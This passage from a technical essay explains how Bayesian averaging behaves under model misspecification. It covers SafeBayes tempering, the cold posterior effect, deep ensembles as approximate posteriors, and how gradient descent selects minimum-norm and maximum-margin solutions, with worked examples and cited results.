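A smaller case shows how examples lying exactly on the correct line can do so much damage. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y have mean 0 at both values, with variance 0.01 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The class contains the models Y = bx + noise, where the noise has the same variance σ² for both values of x.

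The best single model has slope b = 0 and σ² = 0.505. We can compare it with a mixture in which σ² = 0.01 and b is normally distributed with mean 1.41 and variance 2.99. The log losses can be negative because probability densities can exceed 1.

| Forecaster | Log loss at x = 0 | Log loss at x = 1 | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.59 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
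| Mixture | −0.88 | 1.97 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| One random draw from the mixture | −0.88 | 298 | 149 | 3.00 |

The mixture has half the log loss of the best model and three times its squared error. At x = 0 all the slopes give the same forecast, so the mixture's forecast is correctly narrow there. At x = 1 the slopes give different forecasts, so the mixture's forecast is broad enough to compensate for its wrong mean. No single model can give a narrow forecast at one input and a broad one at another, because its noise variance is constant. Every model in the mixture is very poor on its own. Even the best of them, with b = 0 and σ² = 0.01, has an average log loss of about 24.

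A class is convex if every average of its densities is also in the class. The class of linear models is not convex, even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. An average of two normal densities with different means can have two peaks, and no model in the class has that shape.

With a single slope, the posterior would soon learn it and the mixture would collapse. With 50 slopes, the disagreement lasts much longer. In Grünwald and van Ommen's data it arises as follows:

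1. The easy points fit perfectly whatever the slopes are, and a model with many slopes can also fit most of the noisy points. The posterior therefore favours a noise variance below 1/40.
2. At an easy point, the slopes are multiplied by 0, so uncertainty about them doesn't matter and the forecast is very narrow.
3. At a noisy point, uncertainty about the slopes widens the forecast. After 50 examples only about 25 are noisy, so the data say nothing about at least 25 of the 50 directions in which the slopes can vary. For a model with 50 slopes and a given σ², the forecast variance at a noisy point is then about 25 times its value at an easy point, or more.
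4. The average therefore predicts the easy points much better than the best single model does, and this gain outweighs its losses on the noisy points.

Under Bayes' rule, a model's posterior weight depends on how well its predictions, averaged over its possible coefficients, have predicted the data. Large models gain weight because their slopes are the most uncertain.

These results are consistent with the bound from the first section, which limits how much more the model average can lose in total than any hypothesis in the class. For this regression, the preprint puts that limit at about 3 ln n nats, apart from a constant, or 14 nats after 100 examples. The bound doesn't limit how far the average can get ahead. On one run, its total loss was more than 30 nats lower than the best model's after about 90 examples, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression.

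The bound doesn't protect squared error because the two losses are tied together only for single models. A single model's expected log loss is

(squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

so a model whose log loss is close to the minimum must also have close to the lowest squared error. A mixture has no such formula. Someone who only wants low log loss, for instance to compress data, can safely use ordinary Bayesian averaging here, and the preprint recommends it for that purpose.

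A large lead by the Bayesian average over the best model is also a warning sign. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the average's probability for the data divided by that hypothesis's probability would have an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the average leads that hypothesis by at least K nats would be at most e^(−K). For 30 nats this is about one in ten trillion, so a Bayesian who saw such a lead would have good reason to doubt the model or the prior.

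### When the posterior does find the best model

For independent data, a theorem of De Blasi and Walker guarantees that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best model if, for every radius in Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ), finitely many balls of that radius cover the class. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the theorem applies to their experiments with a maximum p, which explains the recovery. It doesn't apply to the class with no maximum, though the posterior still concentrates there if the class is correct. Work by Li suggests that in a convex class, any κ below 1 is enough for concentration under weak conditions. For this regression, however, a convex class would have to allow arbitrary mixtures of normal distributions as noise, which is impractical.

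Even when the posterior does concentrate, a wrong model can delay it. In the preprint's example, the two hypotheses are coins with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8. If the true chance is 0.8, the posterior favours the 0.2 coin after 50 flips in about 2 of 100,000 runs. If the true chance is 0.6, both hypotheses are wrong, and the posterior favours the 0.2 coin in about 10% of runs, although 0.8 is closer to the truth. A large class contains many bad hypotheses, and at any time one of them may be ahead.

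Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* describes a classification problem in which the posterior provably never stops putting most of its weight on some bad classifier, although which one keeps changing. That problem was artificial, and the regression experiments were meant to show similar behaviour in a model that statisticians use every day.

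### SafeBayes

The proposed repair is to temper the posterior with κ below 1 and leave the prior unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen call κ the learning rate and write it as η, but it is unrelated to SGD's step size.

For a small enough κ, the tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different model. Let f*(x, y) be the true density and h* the best hypothesis in the class, and replace each hypothesis h by

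f*(x, y) · [h(y | x) / h*(y | x)]^κ

For h = h* this is the truth. If κ is small enough, the total probability under each of these new hypotheses is at most 1, so they form a legitimate model that contains the truth. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives exactly the tempered posterior, because the factors involving f* and h* are the same for every h and cancel. The theorems for correct models then apply, but learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/κ.

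Since nobody knows f*, the right κ has to come from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen use a procedure called SafeBayes:

1. Choose a grid of values for κ. They used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each κ, go through the examples in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier examples.
3. Calculate the expected log loss on the next example of a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior.
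4. Add up these losses and choose the κ with the lowest total.

The third step is crucial because a standard Bayesian method would score the averaged forecast, which benefits from mixing in a way that a random draw does not, and would choose a κ close to 1. In the small example above, the mixture has an average log loss of 0.54 and a random draw has 149, so SafeBayes would reject that posterior. A second version of SafeBayes scores the forecast made with the posterior's average parameters, which also belongs to the class.

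After 100 examples, SafeBayes chose a κ close to 0.4 on most runs. Both versions then needed about twice as many examples as in the control to reach a given squared error. That is as good as one could expect, because half the examples carry almost no information. In the control, both versions did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

SafeBayes computes a posterior for each value of κ at each example, so 25 values and 100 examples require 2,500 posteriors. The κ it chooses also depends on the order of the examples. The convergence theorem behind it assumes that the densities any two hypotheses assign to an outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, which is false for normal noise.

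### Later tests and objections

Grünwald and van Ommen accept the obvious objection that anyone who plotted these data would see the pile of points at zero and choose another model, and they call their own example "evilly chosen". They report that a smaller effect remains when the easy points have a little noise. One commonly recommended prior prevented the failure when half the points were easy, but not when somewhat more than half were.

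The evidence from real data is mixed. De Heide found that SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London, both of which appear to have uneven noise. An earlier test by Jansen found the opposite on most data sets, but it used a hybrid method that also did badly on the artificial data. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) adds two real data sets on which the Bayesian lasso and horseshoe regression, which shrink most coefficients towards zero, fail. It also adds an artificial example for logistic regression. With the right κ, tempering substantially improved the results.

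*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) found much less benefit for squared error. It tested several ways of choosing κ on linear regressions with uneven or non-normal noise, and the choice hardly affected the error of the estimated coefficients. It mainly affected the spread of the posterior. The two findings are compatible. For a fixed number of inputs and a standard normal prior on the coefficients (scaled by the noise variance), the tempered posterior's average coefficients are

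(I/κ + XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the training inputs and y the outputs. This is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, with a penalty of 1/κ. When there are many examples for each coefficient, XᵀX is much larger than I/κ and the choice of κ hardly matters. With 50 coefficients and 50 informative examples, it matters a great deal.

Tempering doesn't fix every kind of misspecification either. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that there are problems that neither SafeBayes nor any other choice of κ can solve. For example, the hypothesis with the lowest log loss may not be the best one for the task.

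### Cold posteriors in neural networks

For neural networks, tempering in the opposite direction, which sharpens the posterior, seemed to help. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues sampled network weights with careful Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws from a distribution by a long random walk. Averaging predictions over the posterior gave systematically worse results than a single network trained with SGD. Sharpening the posterior significantly improved the averaged predictions of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. This improvement is called the cold posterior effect.

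Wenzel and colleagues raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. For a normal prior with variance s², this is the same as setting κ = 1/T and reducing the prior variance to Ts². Sharpening the posterior this way does not move its highest point, the MAP choice. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates there, so averaging over the posterior gives the same prediction as the MAP choice alone.

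If the model and prior were right, we would not expect any temperature to beat T = 1, so researchers have looked for flaws in both.

The labels may be one cause. Aitchison suggested that benchmark data sets contain mostly images on which human labellers agreed. Suppose an image is included only if three independent labellers give it the same label. If each gives the label "cat" with probability 0.9, all three do so with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, so the posterior with κ = 3 is correct even though it looks cold. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this curation explains only part of the effect, based on Aitchison's own evidence.

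Another is data augmentation, the practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The usual likelihood doesn't describe such data, because the copies are neither new independent examples nor exact repetitions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. Its experiments got nearly the best performance at T = 1, and cooling sometimes made predictions worse. This is the strongest evidence against a general need for cold posteriors, but according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), accounting for augmentation doesn't fully remove the effect for some models.

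Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the normal prior on the weights caused the effect. Fortuin and colleagues later found that priors with heavier tails, which allow occasional large weights, reduce it. But priors learned from data seem to reduce the effect in small models and increase it in large ones.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone. Removing one cause therefore does not necessarily remove the effect, which may be why the experiments seem to disagree. According to the 2023 primer, modelling label noise correctly also helps, again only partly, and the effect is still not completely explained.

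### Underfitting and overfitting

The 2024 thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues that misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. These causes may have that condition in common. It also makes sense of the regression result, where the posterior fitted noise and a κ below 1 helped by giving the data less weight. If a network's posterior is too diffuse to fit the data well, a κ above 1 should help by giving the data more weight.

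The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for another likelihood and prior. For a classifier with two labels and κ = 2, the algebra is short. If the network gives the observed label probability p, then

p² = [p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)] · [p² + (1 − p)²]

The first factor is a proper likelihood, with more confident probabilities than the original. The second doesn't depend on which label occurred, so it acts as part of the prior. With two labels, it is 0.82 if the network gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and 0.5 if it gives them equal probability. Setting κ = 2 therefore amounts to assuming beforehand that most images have a clear label, which is reasonable for curated photographs.

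*Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The networks learned to play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, at five temperatures. Lower temperatures gave clearly better scores, averaged over 50 runs. The paper also cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictions when the sample is large and some other conditions hold. Reinforcement learning starts with very little data, so the proof doesn't rule out an effect there.

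### What tempering implies for SGD

The regression experiments show that sampling from the exact posterior isn't always desirable. With fewer than about 100 observations, single draws from the ordinary posterior had far higher log loss than the best model. If SGD had sampled perfectly from the posterior on these data, each run would have returned one such draw, without the averaging over draws that kept the log loss low.

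SGD's noise is often weak, so it may do well because it samples a cold posterior. It may also do well as an optimizer, since a very cold posterior is practically a single point, the same one that minimizing the loss with weight decay is meant to find. Good results from SGD and from cold posteriors fit both explanations equally well. The cold posterior effect also varies with the labels, the augmentation and the prior, so it gives no general reason to prefer less noise.

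In the Langevin model of SGD, more noise raises the temperature of the whole posterior, including the prior. For linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, this widens the distribution of the coefficients but leaves their average unchanged. SafeBayes improves squared error by moving that average, which in SGD corresponds to stronger weight decay rather than more noise.

In the easy-points data, the gradient variance for each slope around the best model is twice the curvature. The quadratic-bowl formula therefore gives SGD twice the variance in these directions that it would have under a correct model. This resembles halving κ, to about the 0.4 that SafeBayes chose, but SGD would still be centred on the same overfitted coefficients.

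Tuning weight decay by the error of single networks on held-out data is much closer to SafeBayes. A single network is a member of the class, so its score can't benefit from mixing. Grünwald and van Ommen got good squared error in this way when they chose κ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after fitting it to all the others. The same procedure failed badly when they scored the forecasts by log loss instead of squared error.

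## Deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging when no single model is right

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same examples. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the examples in its own random order. For a new input, the ensemble's forecast is the plain average of the networks' probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easier alternative to Bayesian methods.

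Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. They also tried bagging, an older method that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks generally do better with more data. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that five networks were already much better than one, while going beyond ten added little.

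### Combining hypotheses or choosing between them

In the fair-coin example from the first section, both hypotheses are badly wrong, giving heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, but a weighted average of them can be exactly right. With weight w on the 0.8 hypothesis, the average gives heads a probability of 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), which equals 0.5 when w = 4/7 and leaves no avoidable loss. Equal weights do almost as well, with a forecast of 0.45 and an avoidable loss of 0.005 nats per flip.

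A Bayesian with equal prior weights also starts with a forecast of 0.45, but the forecast gets worse with more data. As the posterior concentrates on the 0.8 coin, the avoidable loss rises to 0.223 nats per flip.

This happens because posterior weights represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and data remove that uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call Bayesian averaging "soft model selection" and distinguish it from model combination, which they expect to do better when the true model is outside the class. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* likewise says that if the true explanation is a combination of hypotheses, a Bayesian average may perform worse as data accumulate.

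A Bayesian could avoid the problem by treating every blend of the two coins as a hypothesis and putting a prior on w. The class would then contain the fair coin, and the posterior would concentrate on w = 4/7. So the fixed average does better because it comes from a larger class of predictors, and Bayes' rule works well on that class too.

An ensemble has this advantage only if its members differ. If five training runs all found the better coin, the ensemble would be five copies of the 0.8 coin, with the same avoidable loss as the Bayesian.

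### What the posterior leaves out

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) traces the Bayesian's failure to the PAC-Bayes bound that the posterior minimizes. That bound limits the average individual loss, which is the expected log loss of one hypothesis drawn at random. But the forecaster uses the average of the hypotheses' predictions, whose loss can be much lower. For the two coins with w = 4/7, the average individual loss is 1.040 nats per flip, and the loss of the averaged forecast is 0.693.

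The average individual loss is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on the best single hypothesis minimizes it. With unlimited data, the posterior puts all its weight there. Masegosa proves that this weighting is best only if no average of hypotheses predicts better than the best single one.

The proposed repair is a second-order bound, which gives credit for disagreement. For any set of weights ρ,

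loss of the average ≤ average individual loss − V(ρ)

V(ρ) = E[ Var(p(x)) / (2 · max p(x)²) ]

Here Var(p(x)) is the variance, under the weights ρ, of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to an outcome x, max p(x) is the highest of those probabilities, and E is the average over true outcomes. The formula comes from the curvature of the log loss, because averaging predictions before scoring them helps more when the loss function curves more. The second derivative of −ln p is 1/p², which is at least 1/max p(x)².

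In practice, a learner minimizes a version of this bound that uses the training data and adds a penalty for diverging from the prior. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows. Masegosa also gives a tighter bound with a more complicated variance term. For the two coins and unlimited data, the different criteria lead to these weights:

| What the weights minimize | Weight on 0.8 | Forecast of heads | Avoidable loss per flip |
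|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual loss | 1 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Second-order bound | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.136 |
| Tighter second-order bound | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.049 |
| Loss of the average itself | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second-order bounds recover much of the gain but not all of it, because they underestimate how much disagreement helps.

Masegosa tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of 20 hidden units. Some networks classified the images, and others predicted the lower half of an image from the upper half. All members of an ensemble started from the same weights and saw the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. These ensembles had lower log loss on test images than a single network. Without the variance term, an ensemble of identical networks can be optimal. Ordinary deep ensembles have no such term, and Masegosa hypothesizes that their random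 starting weights provide the diversity instead.

This argument seems to contradict SafeBayes, which is meant to make the posterior concentrate on the best single model. The difference is in the loss. Masegosa's bound applies to the log loss of the averaged forecast, and in the regression with uneven noise, a mixture had excellent log loss but poor squared error.

### Ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages

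Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov take the opposite view in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, arguing that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average. A network's posterior has many separate basins of low loss. Predictions vary little within a basin but a lot between basins, so five networks from five basins can approximate the full average better than a thousand samples from one.

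They checked this on a small regression problem where they could calculate the Bayesian forecast almost exactly. As they added networks, the ensemble's forecast quickly approached the Bayesian one. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to one basin, stayed overconfident in the gaps between the data no matter how many samples they drew.

Wilson and Izmailov also expect a deep ensemble to collapse onto one hypothesis, as the posterior does, since every member is trained to fit the same data with the same architecture. They consider this desirable in many cases, because a large network can compute such a rich class of functions that one of them may explain the data well. On this view, the two coins are a poor model of a neural network.

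As the training set grows, a deep ensemble can keep combining solutions from different basins long after the Bayesian posterior has concentrated on one, because the two weight basins differently. Suppose one basin fits the training data better than another by 0.001 nats per example. With 50,000 examples and all else equal, the posterior gives it e⁵⁰ times as much weight. A deep ensemble weights each basin by how often training ends there, which may hardly change with more data.

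### Comparing ensembles with the posterior itself

Izmailov and colleagues measured how close ensembles come to the Bayesian average for a realistic network in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its path for a long time, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run.

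Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains for a 20-layer image classifier, with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images as training data and no augmentation. They used up to 512 specialized processors, discarded the first 50 samples from each chain and kept the next 240. Each sample required 70,248 gradients, all computed on the full training set. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

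The table compares the HMC average with methods that need less computation. "Same label as HMC" is the share of ordinary test images for which a method's most likely label matches that of the HMC average. For HMC itself, the share is measured between one chain and the other two. Langevin sampling here uses batches. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

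| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 such networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

On ordinary test images, these results support Wilson and Izmailov. The ensemble is much closer to the Bayesian average than a single network is, and about as close as Langevin sampling, which is meant to be Bayesian. The ensemble's accuracy is also only about one percentage point below HMC's. Part of the agreement reflects accuracy, because two good classifiers must agree on most images. But if their errors were independent, the ensemble and HMC would agree on at most about 80% of images.

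The ensemble's probabilities match HMC's less closely than its labels do. The total variation distance between two forecasts is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one into the other. Its average over the test images was 0.115 between the ensemble and HMC, and 0.074 between HMC chains.

The results on corrupted images are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian reading. HMC did slightly worse than a single SGD network and six points worse than the ensemble. Some sampling methods that need less compute than HMC matched its predictions more closely than ordinary Langevin sampling did, but were less accurate than Langevin sampling on these images. If ensembles worked only because they approximate the Bayesian average, a better approximation should not do worse. Lowering the posterior's temperature made HMC considerably more robust to noise in the images. The regret bound from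 the first section does not apply here, because it covers a Bayesian who keeps updating on the data being predicted, and these posteriors stayed fixed after training.

The HMC samples themselves only approximate the posterior. The chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, as measured by a standard test, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out a large region of the posterior that every chain missed.

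Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) also tested the Bayesian reading in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* The hypotheses in a Bayesian average should disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when each is equally unsure about both. They measured disagreement within 13 ensembles of five networks each, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The networks did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but the extra disagreement almost vanished when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. They conclude that the members of an ensemble are not true posterior samples, although the ensemble may still be a biased approximation to the Bayesian average.

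### Would one larger network do as well?

In the coin example, averaging would be unnecessary if the class contained the fair coin. A larger network has a richer class of functions than a smaller one, so using a larger network may be a simpler alternative to an ensemble.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images. Across images, their gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

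An ensemble's Brier score equals the average score of its members minus the variance of their predictions. This variance is exactly how much averaging helps, and in this experiment it also indicated where a larger network would help. Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles had no special robustness. They did better than their members on shifted images, but no better than one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Combining different architectures did not change this.

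They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, because finding a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this result for random-feature regression, a simplified network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. If there are more features than training examples, many settings of the last layer fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Under mild conditions on the features, the average of infinitely many such models, each of finite width, is exactly the same function as one model of infinite width.

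The case of Gaussian features shows why neither a single larger model nor an ensemble of smaller ones has much of an advantage when the number of features is limited. In this case, the variance of a model's prediction is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. With 12 training examples, going from 200 features to 800 divides the variance by 787/187, or about 4.2, while averaging four separate 200-feature models divides it by 4. In experiments on Californian house prices, Dern and colleagues also found that ensembles of ordinary neural networks performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

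In this theory, ensemble members disagree because their width is limited. Each member is a noisy version of the same infinitely wide model, and averaging removes the noise. In the two-coin example, by contrast, the members were wrong in opposite directions, and no member could have matched their average.

The result also matters to anyone who uses disagreement between networks as a warning sign. Dern and colleagues show that the variance within such an ensemble measures how much the prediction would change if the model were wider. With Gaussian features, this variance is proportional to the Bayesian uncertainty about the answer, but with ReLU features the two can differ considerably.

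### How much independently trained networks differ

Averaging helps less when the networks make the same errors. If each of M networks has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of their average error is

v · [c + (1 − c)/M]

With c = 0.5, five networks reduce the variance to 60% of v, ten reduce it to 55%, and no number of networks gets it below 50%. This would explain why the first five networks bring most of the benefit.

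The table above suggests that the networks' errors are highly correlated. Averaging 50 networks lowered the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 16.6% to 11.5%, so about 70% of the errors remained. If the networks had made their errors independently, almost none would have remained. In the Fashion-MNIST test by Mingard and colleagues, where nearly all training runs ended at the same function, an ensemble would almost never predict a different label from a single network.

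Some shared errors are unavoidable because some images are ambiguous or mislabeled. Others arise because all the networks have the same architecture and training data. Averaging cannot remove this second kind, but changing the architecture might.

The difference between combining models and choosing one also applies to models that generate text, though none of these experiments tested them. Suppose one language model's log loss is 0.01 nats per token lower than another's. After 1,000 tokens of a document, a Bayesian who started with equal weights would expect odds of about 22,000 to one in favour of the better model, and would rely almost entirely on its predictions. A fixed average of the two models' predictions would keep using both. Its loss on every token is at most the average of their losses, and it beats the better model overall if the two tend to do badly on different tokens, and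 by a wide enough margin.

The compute needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks, so one bigger model is an attractive alternative to an ensemble of very large language models. The theorem of Dern and colleagues does not show which is better, because it applies only when there are more features than training examples, and large language models usually train on more tokens than they have weights. When random-feature models have fewer features than examples, an ensemble no longer matches a single infinitely wide model. Averaging then acts as a form of regularization and usually improves predictions on new data.

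## Separable data: how gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

Dern and colleagues' theorem relied on how gradient descent behaves in a linear model with more weights than training examples. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. We can see why with one example and two weights.

Suppose the input is x = (1, 2), the target is 5, and the model predicts θ·x = θ₁ + 2θ₂. Every point on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The squared error ½(θ·x − 5)² has the gradient (θ·x − 5)x, so every update is a multiple of (1, 2). From (0, 0), the weights move straight to (1, 2) and stop there, because 1 + 2·2 = 5. From (3, 0), the prediction starts at 3. Adding 0.4 times (1, 2) to the weights raises it to 5, so training ends at (3.4, 0.8).

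The line of perfect fits is at right angles to x, so moving along x leads to the nearest point on it. Gradient descent therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to its start, which is the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. With several examples, every gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so gradient descent from zero never leaves their span, as Marina Meila proves by induction in lecture notes. Momentum and random batches do not change the solution either, according to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017).

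### Random starts as posterior samples

If we now draw the starting weights from a standard Gaussian, their component a along x and their component b at right angles to x are independent standard normal variables. Training moves a to √5, the value that fits the target, and leaves b unchanged.

Bayes' rule does the same if the prior is a standard Gaussian and θ·x must equal 5 exactly. The observation fixes a at √5 and gives no information about b, which keeps its prior distribution. The endpoints of training are therefore exact posterior samples. For the new input (1, 0), both methods give predictions with mean 1 and variance 0.8.

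Alexander Matthews and colleagues presented this method, called sample-then-optimize, at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) attributes it to earlier work by Papandreou and Yuille. All the randomness comes from the starting weights, so the method works even without gradient noise.

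The equivalence holds only for a linear model, because in a nonlinear one the direction of the gradient changes as the weights move, and training then changes b. The starting distribution must also match the prior and have equal variance in every direction.

The data must be free of noise, too. If the model includes noise of variance 1 in the target, the posterior for a has mean 1.86 and variance 1/6, but gradient descent still ends at √5, or 2.24, every time. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe a fix by Osband and colleagues. Each run adds its own random noise to the targets and penalizes moving away from the starting weights.

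Finally, training must converge. Suppose it stops when a has covered five sixths of the distance to √5. The average endpoint is then 1.86, which is right for a noise variance of 1, but the variance is 1/36 instead of 1/6. Stopping early may do less harm in larger problems. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* found that unconverged runs still came close to the posterior both where data were plentiful and far from any data.

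### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with log loss, which changes which fit gradient descent selects. Logistic regression predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x, and its loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The data are separable if some w gets every label right. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w, but doubling the length of a w that gets every label right lowers the loss. No finite w therefore minimizes the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing w's length without limit.

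Soudry and colleagues prove that for every separable data set, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size, this direction converges to that of the solution ŵ of

minimize ‖w‖² subject to yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example n

This is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example. For the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), the argument runs as follows:

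1. Take any w* that separates the data. Its inner product with the gradient is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent drives the gradient to zero, so the weights must go to infinity.
2. Each example pulls w towards yₙxₙ with strength exp(−yₙ w·xₙ). If yₙ w·xₙ is 10 for one example and 15 for another, the first pulls about 150 times as hard. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, still matter.
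3. The final direction is therefore a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative number. This is the optimality condition of the margin problem. Since that problem is convex, the condition guarantees the maximum margin.
4. If w = ŵ ln t after t steps, each support vector pulls with a strength of exp(−ln t) = 1/t, which is also the rate at which ln t grows.

This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof shows. For almost all data sets, w(t) differs from ŵ ln t by a bounded amount, so the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. To halve the error in the direction, you have to square the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

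In the regression example, random starting points gave solutions whose spread matched the posterior. Here every start leads to the same classifier, while a posterior with a Gaussian prior would keep some probability on every separator. With log loss, the limit of gradient descent resembles the most probable hypothesis (the MAP choice). Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Rosset and colleagues that logistic regression with a penalty on ‖w‖² approaches the same direction as the penalty goes to zero. The resemblance also holds before the limit. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) cites a proof that for every smooth convex problem, the paths of gradient descent and the penalized solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees.

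The growing weights can also raise the loss on held-out data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the log loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about every image, including the ones it gets wrong.

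### Stationary points in deeper networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights θ by any positive c multiplies its output f(x) by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalized margin of such a network is the smallest value of y·f(x) in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. They also prove that every limit point of the weights' direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. The proof covers smooth networks trained with small finite steps and ReLU networks trained with infinitesimal steps.

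A linear classifier has only one stationary point, but a network can have many, and some have poor margins. Take two ReLU neurons, each of which sees one input:

f(x) = v₁·r(u₁x₁) + v₂·r(u₂x₂)

The only training example is (1, 2), with label +1, and u₁, v₁ and v₂ start positive. If u₂ starts negative, the second neuron outputs zero on this example, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. Training still increases u₁ and v₁, and the normalized margin approaches ½. If u₂ starts positive, the second neuron grows faster than the first because its input is twice as large, and the normalized margin approaches 1, the highest possible value. Both endpoints are stationary points.

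The theorem does not establish whether the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever.

### Other optimizers, other norms

The maximum margin depends on how you measure the size of the weights, and different optimizers correspond to different measures. The table shows the directions that three methods reach, starting from zero weights, when the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label +1.

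| Method | Measure of size | Direction | Label for (3, −1) | Label for (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (1, 2) | + | − |
| Adam, without its stability constant | Largest weight | (1, 1) | + | + |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | − | − |

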